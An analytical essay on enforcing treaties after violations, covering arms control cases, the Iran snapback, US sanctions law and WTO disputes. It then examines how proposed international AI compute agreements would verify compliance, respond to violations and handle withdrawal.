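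| Russia suspends the CFE treaty, 2007 | Ratification of an updated treaty | NATO members did not ratify it, and later withheld data |
| Russia suspends New START, 2023 | An end to US support for Ukraine, and talks that included Britain and France | The Biden administration continued to support Ukraine and withheld data |
| US countermeasures under New START, 2023 | Inspections, data and commission meetings | Russia resumed none of them |
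| NATO members suspend the CFE treaty, 2023 | An end to one-sided limits | Russia stayed out |

None of the four steps achieved what the state taking it had asked for, although NATO freed itself from the CFE limits. Four cases are too few to show that suspension never works, and three of them took place during the war in Ukraine, when each side had far more at stake than the treaties. Still, they suggest that suspension is a poor way to change a government's mind about something it considers more important than the agreement.

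Russia's conduct under New START also suggests that a violator may value one part of a treaty and not another. Russia gave up the inspections but promised to keep to the limits, and later offered to extend them. This is consistent with Russia still wanting to restrain American forces but no longer wanting American inspectors. It may also have wanted to look responsible, which was easy because it had no immediate need to add warheads.

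If Russia did value the limits, a threat to abandon them might have had more effect than withholding data. But the United States valued them too, and carrying out the threat would have freed Russia to expand its arsenal. The United States was probably right not to risk this in 2023, when it had no urgent need for more warheads.

### Withholding one benefit

Article 60 allows a party to suspend part of a treaty rather than all of it, and a countermeasure can be narrower still. Such a response should take away something the violator uses and the injured state can do without. Landing rights meet both conditions, because an airline loses money every day it cannot fly a route. The American measures under New START met only the second condition. Russia had not asked to inspect an American site since February 2020, so its inspectors were not using the visas they lost. The data the United States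 withheld may have been worth more to Russia, but Russia had already decided it could manage without them when it stopped sending its own.

The narrow measures had other advantages. The United States lost almost no information, because Russia had already stopped its side of the exchange. The measures were also easy to reverse and gave Russia no new excuse to exceed the warhead limit. In May 2023 Washington even published the totals for its own forces, a small part of the withheld data, to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. In the CFE treaty, cutting off only Russia let the other members keep exchanging data and inspecting one another for another 12 years. That is good evidence that a narrow response can preserve the rest of an agreement, but there is much less evidence that it can bring the violator back into compliance. Syria's loss of its voting rights in the OPCW did not bring it back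 into compliance either.

The injured state can also do more of what the treaty already allows. In 2023 the United States could have deployed up to 131 more warheads without exceeding New START's limit, while Russia, on its last declared figures, could legally have added one. Deploying more American warheads would have put some military pressure on Russia without releasing it from any of its obligations. It would also have cost money, and Russia might have responded by abandoning the limit. None of the four American countermeasures involved deploying more warheads.

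## Can a response be made automatic?

Suspension, countermeasures and extra warheads all require a government to act after a violation, when it has more to lose by acting. A government could avoid this problem by deciding on a penalty in advance and arranging for it to take effect unless somebody stops it.

Diplomats and legislators have tried to build automatic responses into UN sanctions on Iran, American aid to Pakistan and rulings on world trade. They made some steps automatic, but each arrangement still depended on decisions that someone could delay, avoid or block.

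### How the Iran snapback worked

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. According to a United Nations summary, the American representative told the Security Council that Iran would give up two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and 98 percent of its enriched uranium.

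Lifting the UN sanctions on Iran was risky for the Western governments because Russia or China could veto new sanctions if Iran later broke the nuclear deal. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal, addressed this risk with a "snapback", a procedure that restores the sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

A participant in the deal starts the process by notifying the Council of something it "believes constitutes significant non-performance", which it doesn't have to prove. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must. Unless the Council adopts the resolution, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day. The sanctions return whether the resolution fails or never reaches a vote, so a president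 couldn't stop them by refusing to hold the vote.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
| What the resolution needs | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto |
| Result if it fails | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Whom a veto helps | The accused state | The accuser |

The state that complained could stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem was resolved. The snapback was also set to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. If nobody had used it by then, the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda.

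The resolution records Iran's counter-threat to treat the return of any sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. A complaint would therefore probably end the agreement it was meant to enforce. It would also bring back all six resolutions at once, however small the violation. This gave anyone who wanted to keep the deal a strong reason to overlook a lot of cheating.

### Who would pull the trigger?

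The United States, the first country to try, had already left the deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran observed them for about another year and then began to exceed them in stages.

In August 2020 the United States notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. Washington argued that it could use the snapback because Resolution 2231 still listed the United States by name as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 members, including Britain, France and Germany, disagreed because the United States had announced two years earlier that it was ending its participation. The Council's president took no action. In September Washington declared that the sanctions were back, but the UN secretariat did not restore them and almost no other government recognised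 them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The American reading of the text was defensible. But the procedure had no judge to rule on who counted as a participant, so the answer depended on what other governments would accept.

Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, were clearly still participants. On 14 January 2020 they activated the deal's dispute procedure, which could have brought the matter to the Security Council in about five weeks, but they waited more than five years. Meanwhile, Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), a report by the secretary-general, cites IAEA findings that Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent. Its stock of enriched uranium had grown to nearly 50 times what the deal allowed.

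These violations were serious and the evidence was strong. The E3 held off on snapback mainly because they hoped to bring both Iran and the United States back into the deal, and triggering it would have ended the talks on their return. They could also use snapback only once, so holding it in reserve left Iran with something to lose.

Another supposedly automatic step, the IAEA board's report of non-compliance to the Security Council, stalled in 2025. On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The finding concerned Iran's inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not the 2015 deal. Inspectors had found traces of processed uranium at undeclared sites, and for years Iran had failed to explain them credibly. But in its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement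 with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board put off deciding on "the timing and content" of the report to the Council. It also supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States, which a referral might have upset.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June. An operation as large as Israel's takes months to prepare, so the board's finding is very unlikely to have caused it. Afterwards Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged sites, and the IAEA could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. If enriched further, that uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

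By then the E3 had less than four months before the snapback expired. They offered Iran an extension if it resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. They notified the Council on 28 August, with 51 days left. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but the E3 did not think Iran had met their conditions.

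On 19 September, four Council members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that a proposal to extend the relief failed by the same margin a week later. The 30 days ended on 27 September and the sanctions returned.

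The snapback succeeded because it reversed the question being voted on. If the E3 had needed to propose new sanctions and every member had kept to its position, the proposal would have won exactly the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China would have vetoed it. Under the snapback, Britain and France did not even need their vetoes, because the other side was five votes short.

The expiry date mattered too. For five years, the E3 could put off the decision without losing the snapback, but in the autumn of 2025 waiting would have meant losing it permanently. Such a deadline can overcome procrastination, but it may also force a government to act at a bad time. The E3 offered an extension because they preferred to keep the threat and go on negotiating.

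### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

Russia and China had voted for the snapback in 2015, along with every other member of the Council. When the E3 used it, both said the move was void. In a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, Russia argued that the process had to begin with the deal's own dispute procedure, which it said the participants had never properly activated. It also said the E3 had broken the deal themselves and so could not invoke the snapback.

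The last charge had some basis, because in October 2023 the E3 cited Iran's violations and kept certain sanctions that the deal scheduled them to lift. But Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, and it does not require a complaining state to have complied with the deal itself. Britain replied that the text required only a participant's notification, which is the more natural reading. China's complaint that the American withdrawal had started the crisis is a stronger argument about fairness, since Iran was keeping to the limits when the United States withdrew in 2018, but it has little bearing on whether the E3 followed the procedure.

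The two sides disagree about whether the snapback was valid, so they also disagree about what is still in force. If it was valid, it cancelled the expiry date, and Resolution 2231 and the old sanctions both remain in force. If it was void, the resolution and all its restrictions ended on 18 October 2025. The UN secretariat treated the snapback as valid and restored the sanctions list. On 2 December 2026 Iran was still protesting that the secretary-general had no authority to report on the resolution, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

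Although Russia and China could not veto the sanctions, they could obstruct the bodies that supervise them. A committee of Council members, called the 1737 Committee, is supposed to oversee the sanctions and report every 90 days. Its members have to agree on a chair. In March 2026 the United States accused Russia and China of preventing an appointment, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Russia said that it and China had also blocked the Council's whole programme of work for March over the issue, according to a United Nations meeting transcript.

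The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the committee still had no chair in September and could not do any work. A panel of experts should have been investigating sanctions evasion, but Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates the secretariat proposed in April. The committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out, but the panel's mandate needs renewing. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal, although 11 members voted for it.

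Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because the veto does not apply to votes on procedure. They objected to the agenda in March, and again at meetings covered in the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* and *Non-proliferation*, and lost by 11 votes to 2. In June Liberia proposed that the secretariat report on the sanctions until the committee could function. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* describes another option, a monitoring team outside the UN like the one for North Korea. In October the American representative told the Council that the United States was working on an independent multilateral mechanism.

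The restored sanctions ban arms sales to Iran and trade in missile technology, and freeze some Iranian assets. They do not ban Iranian oil exports, and the American sanctions in force since 2018 were already much heavier. So the snapback probably added little economic pressure, even in countries that apply it.

It is hard to judge the effect on Iran's nuclear programme because Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a new war. The IAEA then lost track of material and equipment at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities. On 17 June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that provided for diluting the enriched uranium under the agency's supervision, but by September they were attacking each other again. On 9 September the IAEA board sent the Security Council the report it had put off for 15 months. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear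 watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), the vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and Russia and China would probably veto any new penalties.

Iran says that military attacks make safe inspections impossible. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Council in October that inspectors had been ready to return for months. Arab News reported in *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* that remote monitoring had found no sign that Iran was rebuilding the bombed sites. On 19 November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors had still not entered those sites. In the previous quarter, they had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

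There is no sign so far that the snapback has brought Iran closer to compliance, and diplomatic pressure had at least one clear harmful effect. Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement on inspections when the IAEA board passed another resolution in November 2025 demanding full cooperation and information about the uranium (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

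American law uses a different device, the certification trigger, in which a penalty depends on what an official formally certifies or determines. Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, American aid and weapons transfers to Pakistan would stop automatically unless the president certified every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

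Pakistan was then the main supply route for the Afghan fighters whom the United States was arming against the Soviet army. A Senate committee had backed a stricter test that would have required the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a bomb. The Reagan administration could hardly have met that test, but it could accept the Pressler Amendment, which in practice allowed aid to Pakistan to continue.

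Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed the certification every year until 1989. In 1987 Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, told an American magazine that his country could build a bomb whenever it wished. By then the administration had to read the word "possess" narrowly to justify signing. It held that a country with the unassembled parts of a bomb did not possess a device. This reading may have been legally correct, but it also let the president avoid a penalty he did not want to impose.

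The Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and the United States stopped most aid and withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. Critics concluded that the law took effect once Washington no longer needed Pakistan. This probably explains much of the decision, but not all of it, because Bush had certified once more after the Soviet withdrawal. In 1990 American intelligence agencies also had new evidence that Pakistan had made the cores of nuclear weapons.

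The earlier certifications were defensible, because cutting off aid to Pakistan in 1986 would have endangered the campaign in Afghanistan and might not have stopped the bomb. The cutoff in 1990 did not stop it, and the United States lost much of its influence with the Pakistani army as a result. But the law did make the president sign a judgement each year. Without it, the aid could have continued after 1990 because nobody had to make a decision.

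### The sanctions of 1998

In 1994 Congress passed a law, often called the Glenn Amendment, that left much less room for interpretation. If the president determined that a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers had exploded a nuclear device, the law required a fixed list of sanctions. The president could delay them briefly but could not waive them without Congress.

India announced nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and on 13 May President Clinton imposed the sanctions that US law required. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May and came under the same sanctions on 30 May. The United States ended most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit to both countries, and opposed lending to them by the World Bank and similar institutions. The tests broke no treaty that bound either country, since neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the US response shows how fast a government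 can act when the violator announces the facts and the law specifies the penalty. The sanctions on India came two days after its first test, whereas the United States took six years after the first Russian missile test to publicly find a violation.

The penalty did not deter either country. India's leaders knew about the law and tested anyway. After India's tests, Clinton telephoned Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered rewards for not testing. India's bomb and public pressure at home influenced Sharif more than the threat of sanctions or the offer of rewards.

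Congress started to undo the sanctions within weeks. The ban on credit covered the guarantees that Pakistan used to buy American wheat, and farmers stood to lose a large sale in July. The Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt food, and Clinton signed the exemption on 14 July. In October Congress allowed him to waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it made that power permanent. President George W. Bush removed the remaining sanctions on 22 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan after the September 11 attacks.

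The law also hurt Pakistan much more than India, which had tested first but had a larger economy. Pakistan depended on foreign loans and came close to default, so by the end of 1998 the United States was supporting emergency lending to it. A president free to choose the penalties might have matched them better to each case.

The sanctions were imposed automatically, but keeping them in place still depended on politics. Wheat farmers had the same influence in 1998 as grain farmers had in 1981, when Reagan lifted the embargo on the Soviet Union, and they got their exemption more quickly.

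### Trade rulings that the loser cannot block

Trade law has a longer record with reversed defaults. Before 1995, members of the world trade agreement could ask a panel of experts to rule on a dispute, but the ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing country could block it. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it, and the winning country is unlikely to agree. This rule is called reverse consensus, and members have never used it to reject a ruling.

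The same rule covers penalties. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs, and gets it unless every member objects. The retaliation may do no more than offset the harm to the winner's trade, but it can still work. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The WTO's appeals body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President Bush lifted the tariffs in December.

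The winner of a trade dispute still has to decide to retaliate, which is much easier for the European Union than for a small country. Antigua won a case against the United States over online gambling in 2005 and later received permission to retaliate. It did not, because higher trade barriers would have hurt its own consumers more than they hurt the American economy.

The appointment of judges was a more serious weakness. The appeals body had seven members, three of whom heard each case, and the WTO appointed them by ordinary consensus, so any country could block an appointment. The United States had complained for years that the body missed its deadlines, treated its own decisions as binding precedent and invented obligations that countries had never accepted. The Obama administration blocked one reappointment in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked all appointments. In December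 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, and the body could no longer hear new appeals.

A country that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can now appeal to a body that has no judges. The ruling cannot take effect while the appeal is pending, so the appeal blocks it indefinitely. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case the European Union had brought over Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. By the end of 2024, 130 members were supporting a proposal to fill the vacancies, and the United States had rejected it more than 80 times.

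Some of the American complaints were fair, and other governments shared them. Reverse consensus may also have made the conflict worse. Before 1995, a government that found a ruling intolerable could block it and leave the rest of the system intact. Afterwards, it could stop unwelcome rulings only by attacking the body that issued them. Russia and China were in a similar position over Iran in 2026, when they could not veto the sanctions and instead prevented the committee and its experts from working.

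The European Union, China and other World Trade Organization members agreed in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. This largely preserves the old system for countries that join, but it does not bind the United States.

### How much to decide in advance

Nobody has tied a serious penalty directly to a sensor or an inspector's reading, with good reason, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones when cheating is rare. Suppose inspectors carry out 600 checks a year and one check in 200 gives a false alarm. That produces three false alarms a year, or 30 in a decade. If a state cheats once in that decade and the inspectors catch it, only one alarm in 31 is genuine. A penalty that followed every alarm would nearly always punish an innocent state. In August 1997, for example, such a penalty would have punished Russia for the earthquake under the Kara Sea.

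Someone therefore has to judge whether a reported violation is real, and that person may have reasons to decide that it isn't. Drafters can reduce the room for judgement by choosing a trigger that is easy to observe, such as a nuclear explosion. But a state can also see from a clear trigger how far it can go without setting off the response. Pakistan could keep its American aid as long as it did not assemble a bomb, and while the aid continued, it made nearly everything it needed for one.

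An automatic penalty also leaves a government with less to bargain with. Once the 1998 sanctions were in force, Clinton could not offer to lift them in return for Indian concessions until Congress gave him the power. The snapback left more room to bargain, because its 30-day countdown put Iran under pressure while the E3 could still withdraw the complaint. In 2025 the countdown produced offers from both sides but no settlement. It might have achieved more if it had not come two months after a war.

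A smaller penalty can deter more than a large one that nobody wants to use. Suppose that every violation is detected and that a violator would lose 60 from a full snapback. If it expects the other parties to use snapback against only one violation in ten, its expected loss is 6. If they could restore a single group of sanctions, worth 20, and would do so half the time, its expected loss would be 10. The E3 had no such option under Resolution 2231. They could complain to the Council and risk the whole deal, or keep protesting, as they did while Iran's stock of uranium grew.

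The drafters could also have protected the supervising bodies. Russia and China would have had much less to block in 2026 if the panel of experts had continued until the Council voted to end it, and if an acting chair had taken over the committee whenever members could not agree on a chair. Both countries could still have ignored the sanctions within their own territory, since no voting rule can make a great power enforce a decision it rejects.

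Negotiators may struggle to get even the 2015 terms again. Russia and China accepted the snapback when the alternative was no deal with Iran, and they have now seen other countries use it over their objections. Resolution 2231 also states that the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other country.

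## What do proposed AI agreements say should follow a violation?

No government has signed a treaty that limits how powerful an AI model may be, but researchers have drafted some. The drafts borrow heavily from arms control, so they raise the same questions that made the Iran snapback hard to use: who decides that a state has cheated, and who can block the response.

### What the agreements would limit

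A company trains an AI model by running data through a program and adjusting the program's billions of internal numbers until it performs well. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Using the finished model, known as inference, also takes computation. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised AI chips. These chips are expensive and only a few factories can make them, so a treaty could limit AI by controlling them.

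The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely be a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. States would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored building.

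Scher and colleagues would also ban some research. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability each year to about a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, a fixed training compute threshold would permit increasingly capable models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitoring into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a state used its declared chips as it claims, and that it has no hidden chips or hidden uses of the declared ones. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this. One relies on security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence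 agencies. States could start using these last three fairly soon, but a state trying to cheat could probably evade the three technical methods until researchers improve them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that physical access can often make up for missing verification technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and rerun samples of its declared work at a site both sides trust. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a forbidden training run.

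### Much less about the response

Researchers have written much less about what should happen when a check fails. Scher and Thiergart explicitly leave out enforcement, as do Baker and colleagues, who compare this to nuclear treaties, where the IAEA verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states. Separating the two subjects is reasonable for research, but in Syria and North Korea the response stalled after the IAEA referred the cases.

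The Safe AI Forum published the newest study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November. The study, whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three approaches to checking AI commitments, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The abstract also covers lessons from past cooperation and joint research on verification, but does not mention how either country should respond to a violation.

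Baker and colleagues sketch some options. When the evidence is ambiguous, a state could ask for clarification, investigate the suspect site more closely or demand more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, it could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. It could also impose a partial penalty, to deter a state from committing a series of ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. For clear and serious violations, the options include sanctions, export controls, breaking the rules in return, and cyber or military attacks.

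Baker and colleagues write that these responses would ideally harm both sides so much that they would deter cheating and nobody would have to carry them out. But, as with harsher sanctions, the harm to the responding state also makes it less likely to respond.

Companies own many of the chips, so investigators may also have to establish whether a government was behind a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A government that reported an illegal training run would probably be innocent, while one that stayed silent might be complicit or might have missed the run.

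### MIRI's two drafts

The fullest plan for responding to a violation exists in two versions that share much of their wording. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and offer it as an illustration. The other is the report by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025. The deadlines, penalties and rules on force are the same in both, but the bodies that apply them are very different. The clauses below come from Scher and colleagues unless the website's draft is named.

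A state that suspects another of a violation must notify that state, the Executive Council and the head of the technical staff. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days for an explanation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection.

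Once the council approves an inspection, the suspected state has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials from another member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the complaining state and the suspected state must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

The council has no deadline for approving an inspection or for deciding whether a state broke the agreement. Inspectors would get in on the sixth day if the council approved an inspection as soon as the five days ran out, but they might never get in if its members disagreed.

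Whether six days is fast enough depends on how many chips the violator has. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The table extends this estimate to larger clusters, optimistically assuming they run just as efficiently.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
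| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A site with 10,000 chips could pass the legal limit before its government had to acknowledge the question. But Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, and a run a hundred times larger than the limit would take the same site four months. The fastest sites are also the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

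If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military force. Giving up hardware punishes the violator, because it ends up with fewer chips than if it had complied, and makes a second attempt harder. The council could also match the penalty to the violation, unlike the E3, who could only restore all the UN sanctions on Iran or none.

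Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, responds that political will for many policies appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or near miss. This is a fair reply about signing an agreement, but it is less convincing about enforcing one, because the halt might have to last for decades and the scare that persuaded one set of leaders to sign might not persuade their successors to punish a violation.

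### Could the United States or China block a finding against itself?

The council in Scher and colleagues' draft starts with two members, the United States and China. All its "proactive" decisions, including those on challenge inspections, need consensus. The draft does not require an accused member to recuse itself, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, a finding against itself and any penalty.

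The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer could argue that a finding is not a proactive decision and needs no consensus. But MIRI describes the council as working by "unanimous consensus". A different voting rule would not help much. The council has two members, so a majority would still require both. If the accused had to stand aside, its accuser would decide the case alone. Adding members while keeping the consensus rule would only give more members a veto.

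Scher and colleagues keep the council small because, they argue, no AI agreement can work without both countries, and fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster as the technology develops. They also expect each country to insist on verifying the other for itself, so the technical staff must give both governments everything it collects. In a dispute between the two, each side would reach its own verdict, much as under the US–Soviet treaties. The two could act quickly against any other state if they agreed, because that state would have no vote.

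The website's draft has a larger council in which nobody has a veto.

| | Website's draft | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones | The United States and China, with room for more |
| Vote needed for an inspection or a finding | Majority | Consensus |
| Can an accused state block it alone? | No | Yes, if it is on the council |
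| Who gets data on declared training runs | The treaty's agency, which shares evidence with all parties if it finds a violation | The technical staff, the United States and China |
| Remote shutdown of chips | Not listed | Possible, if the council decides on it |

The If Anyone Builds It council is more likely to reach a verdict against a great power and to give other countries the evidence for it. But a verdict would not make the United States or China comply, just as the OPCW's votes did not make Assad comply. Both countries might also refuse to join an agreement that let eight other countries send inspectors into their most sensitive data centres. They seem more likely to sign Scher and colleagues' version, but it would provide no collective judgement on the two states that matter most.

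Their version does give each country some peaceful leverage over the other. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either may refuse. Sales of chip-making equipment between members need the council's consensus. Disagreement in these cases stops the training run or sale, rather than stopping the response as it does in a dispute about a violation. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese project and China blocked an inspection, American inspectors could refuse to approve any of China's training runs in this range until China allowed the inspection.

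Scher and colleagues don't present this as a penalty, but it would deprive the violator of something it uses, with little direct harm to the other side. China could do the same to American companies. A government gambling on secretly building superintelligence might not care much about losing medium-sized training runs.

Another clause requires operators to switch off their chips whenever the technical staff cannot verify that the chips are doing only permitted work. This puts the burden of proof on the suspect, but either council member can veto the technical staff's decisions, so the clause is weaker than it looks.

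### Sabotage and military force

Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take protective actions without the council's permission. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must keep its action proportionate, publish its reasons and targets, and stop once the threat has gone. It may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

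The draft's definitions make the trigger easier to meet than it first appears. Unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an accuser would have to prove only the size of the training run, not what anyone intended. As with the American law on nuclear tests, this leaves less room for a government to pretend nothing has happened. The assumption also covers a company that exceeds the limit by mistake. That company's country would have to rely on the rules that protective actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

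Most arms control agreements leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think a clear threat deters better. Stating it also lets them limit when and how force is used. They expect that leaders who understood the danger would use force regardless of a treaty's terms, and MIRI presents the inspections and dispute procedures as a way to avoid this. The rule that states must gather their chips into declared buildings serves the same purpose, because chips in known places are easier to disable.

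Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the Stuxnet cyberattack, with which the United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many Iranian centrifuges. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop dangerous programmes, but they are poor evidence that force restores compliance. Iraq kept inspectors out for years after it was bombed, and Iran has kept them out of the damaged sites.

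An obvious objection is that the attacker judges its own evidence. The United States and Britain thought their evidence about Iraqi weapons was credible in 2003. The council's review would offer little protection in a conflict between its two members. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, the council could condemn the attack only with American consent and approve it only with Chinese consent. The promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the draft's conditions, and a country whose data centre had been bombed would probably deny that the attack met them.

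A state that never joined has made no such promise, so Scher and colleagues rely instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". They argue that the speed and scale of the threat may justify acting before an attack. Many governments would probably reject that reading, especially those that did not believe superintelligence was close or dangerous.

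Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. They hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling first. That is plausible when a third country is the suspect, but a dispute between the United States and China may not produce a ruling.

### Leaving the agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests, wording taken from earlier treaties. The state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must, under supervision, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it still faces protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence.

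This is meant to solve the problem that ending or suspending a treaty usually frees the violator from its duties. On paper, a state that left would lose its AI industry and remain exposed to attack. But a state leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to surrender its chips first. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, citing North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

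They mention stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that shut the chips down permanently, or place important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Either country could use its shutdown switch alone, bypassing the council's voting rule. But either could also destroy much of the other's AI industry because of a false alarm, so each would have to place great trust in its rival's judgement.

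### Chips that enforce the rules

Shutdown switches would still leave the decision to a government. In *Part III* of a series on AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider whether chips could enforce some rules by themselves. They propose attaching a secure, tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. This processor could prove what the chip had done or prevent it from doing certain things. They compare two kinds of agreement that could use this technology.

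In a verification-based agreement, the chips only provide evidence. Each state uses them to show that it is complying, on the understanding that the others will retaliate if it stops doing so, probably in part by breaking the rules too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, such as training above a threshold without a safety check. They accept new rules only if all or a large share of the participating states have signed the change electronically. One government could not switch the rules off on its own, but it could leave gradually by making chips without the secure processor, which would give others time to react.

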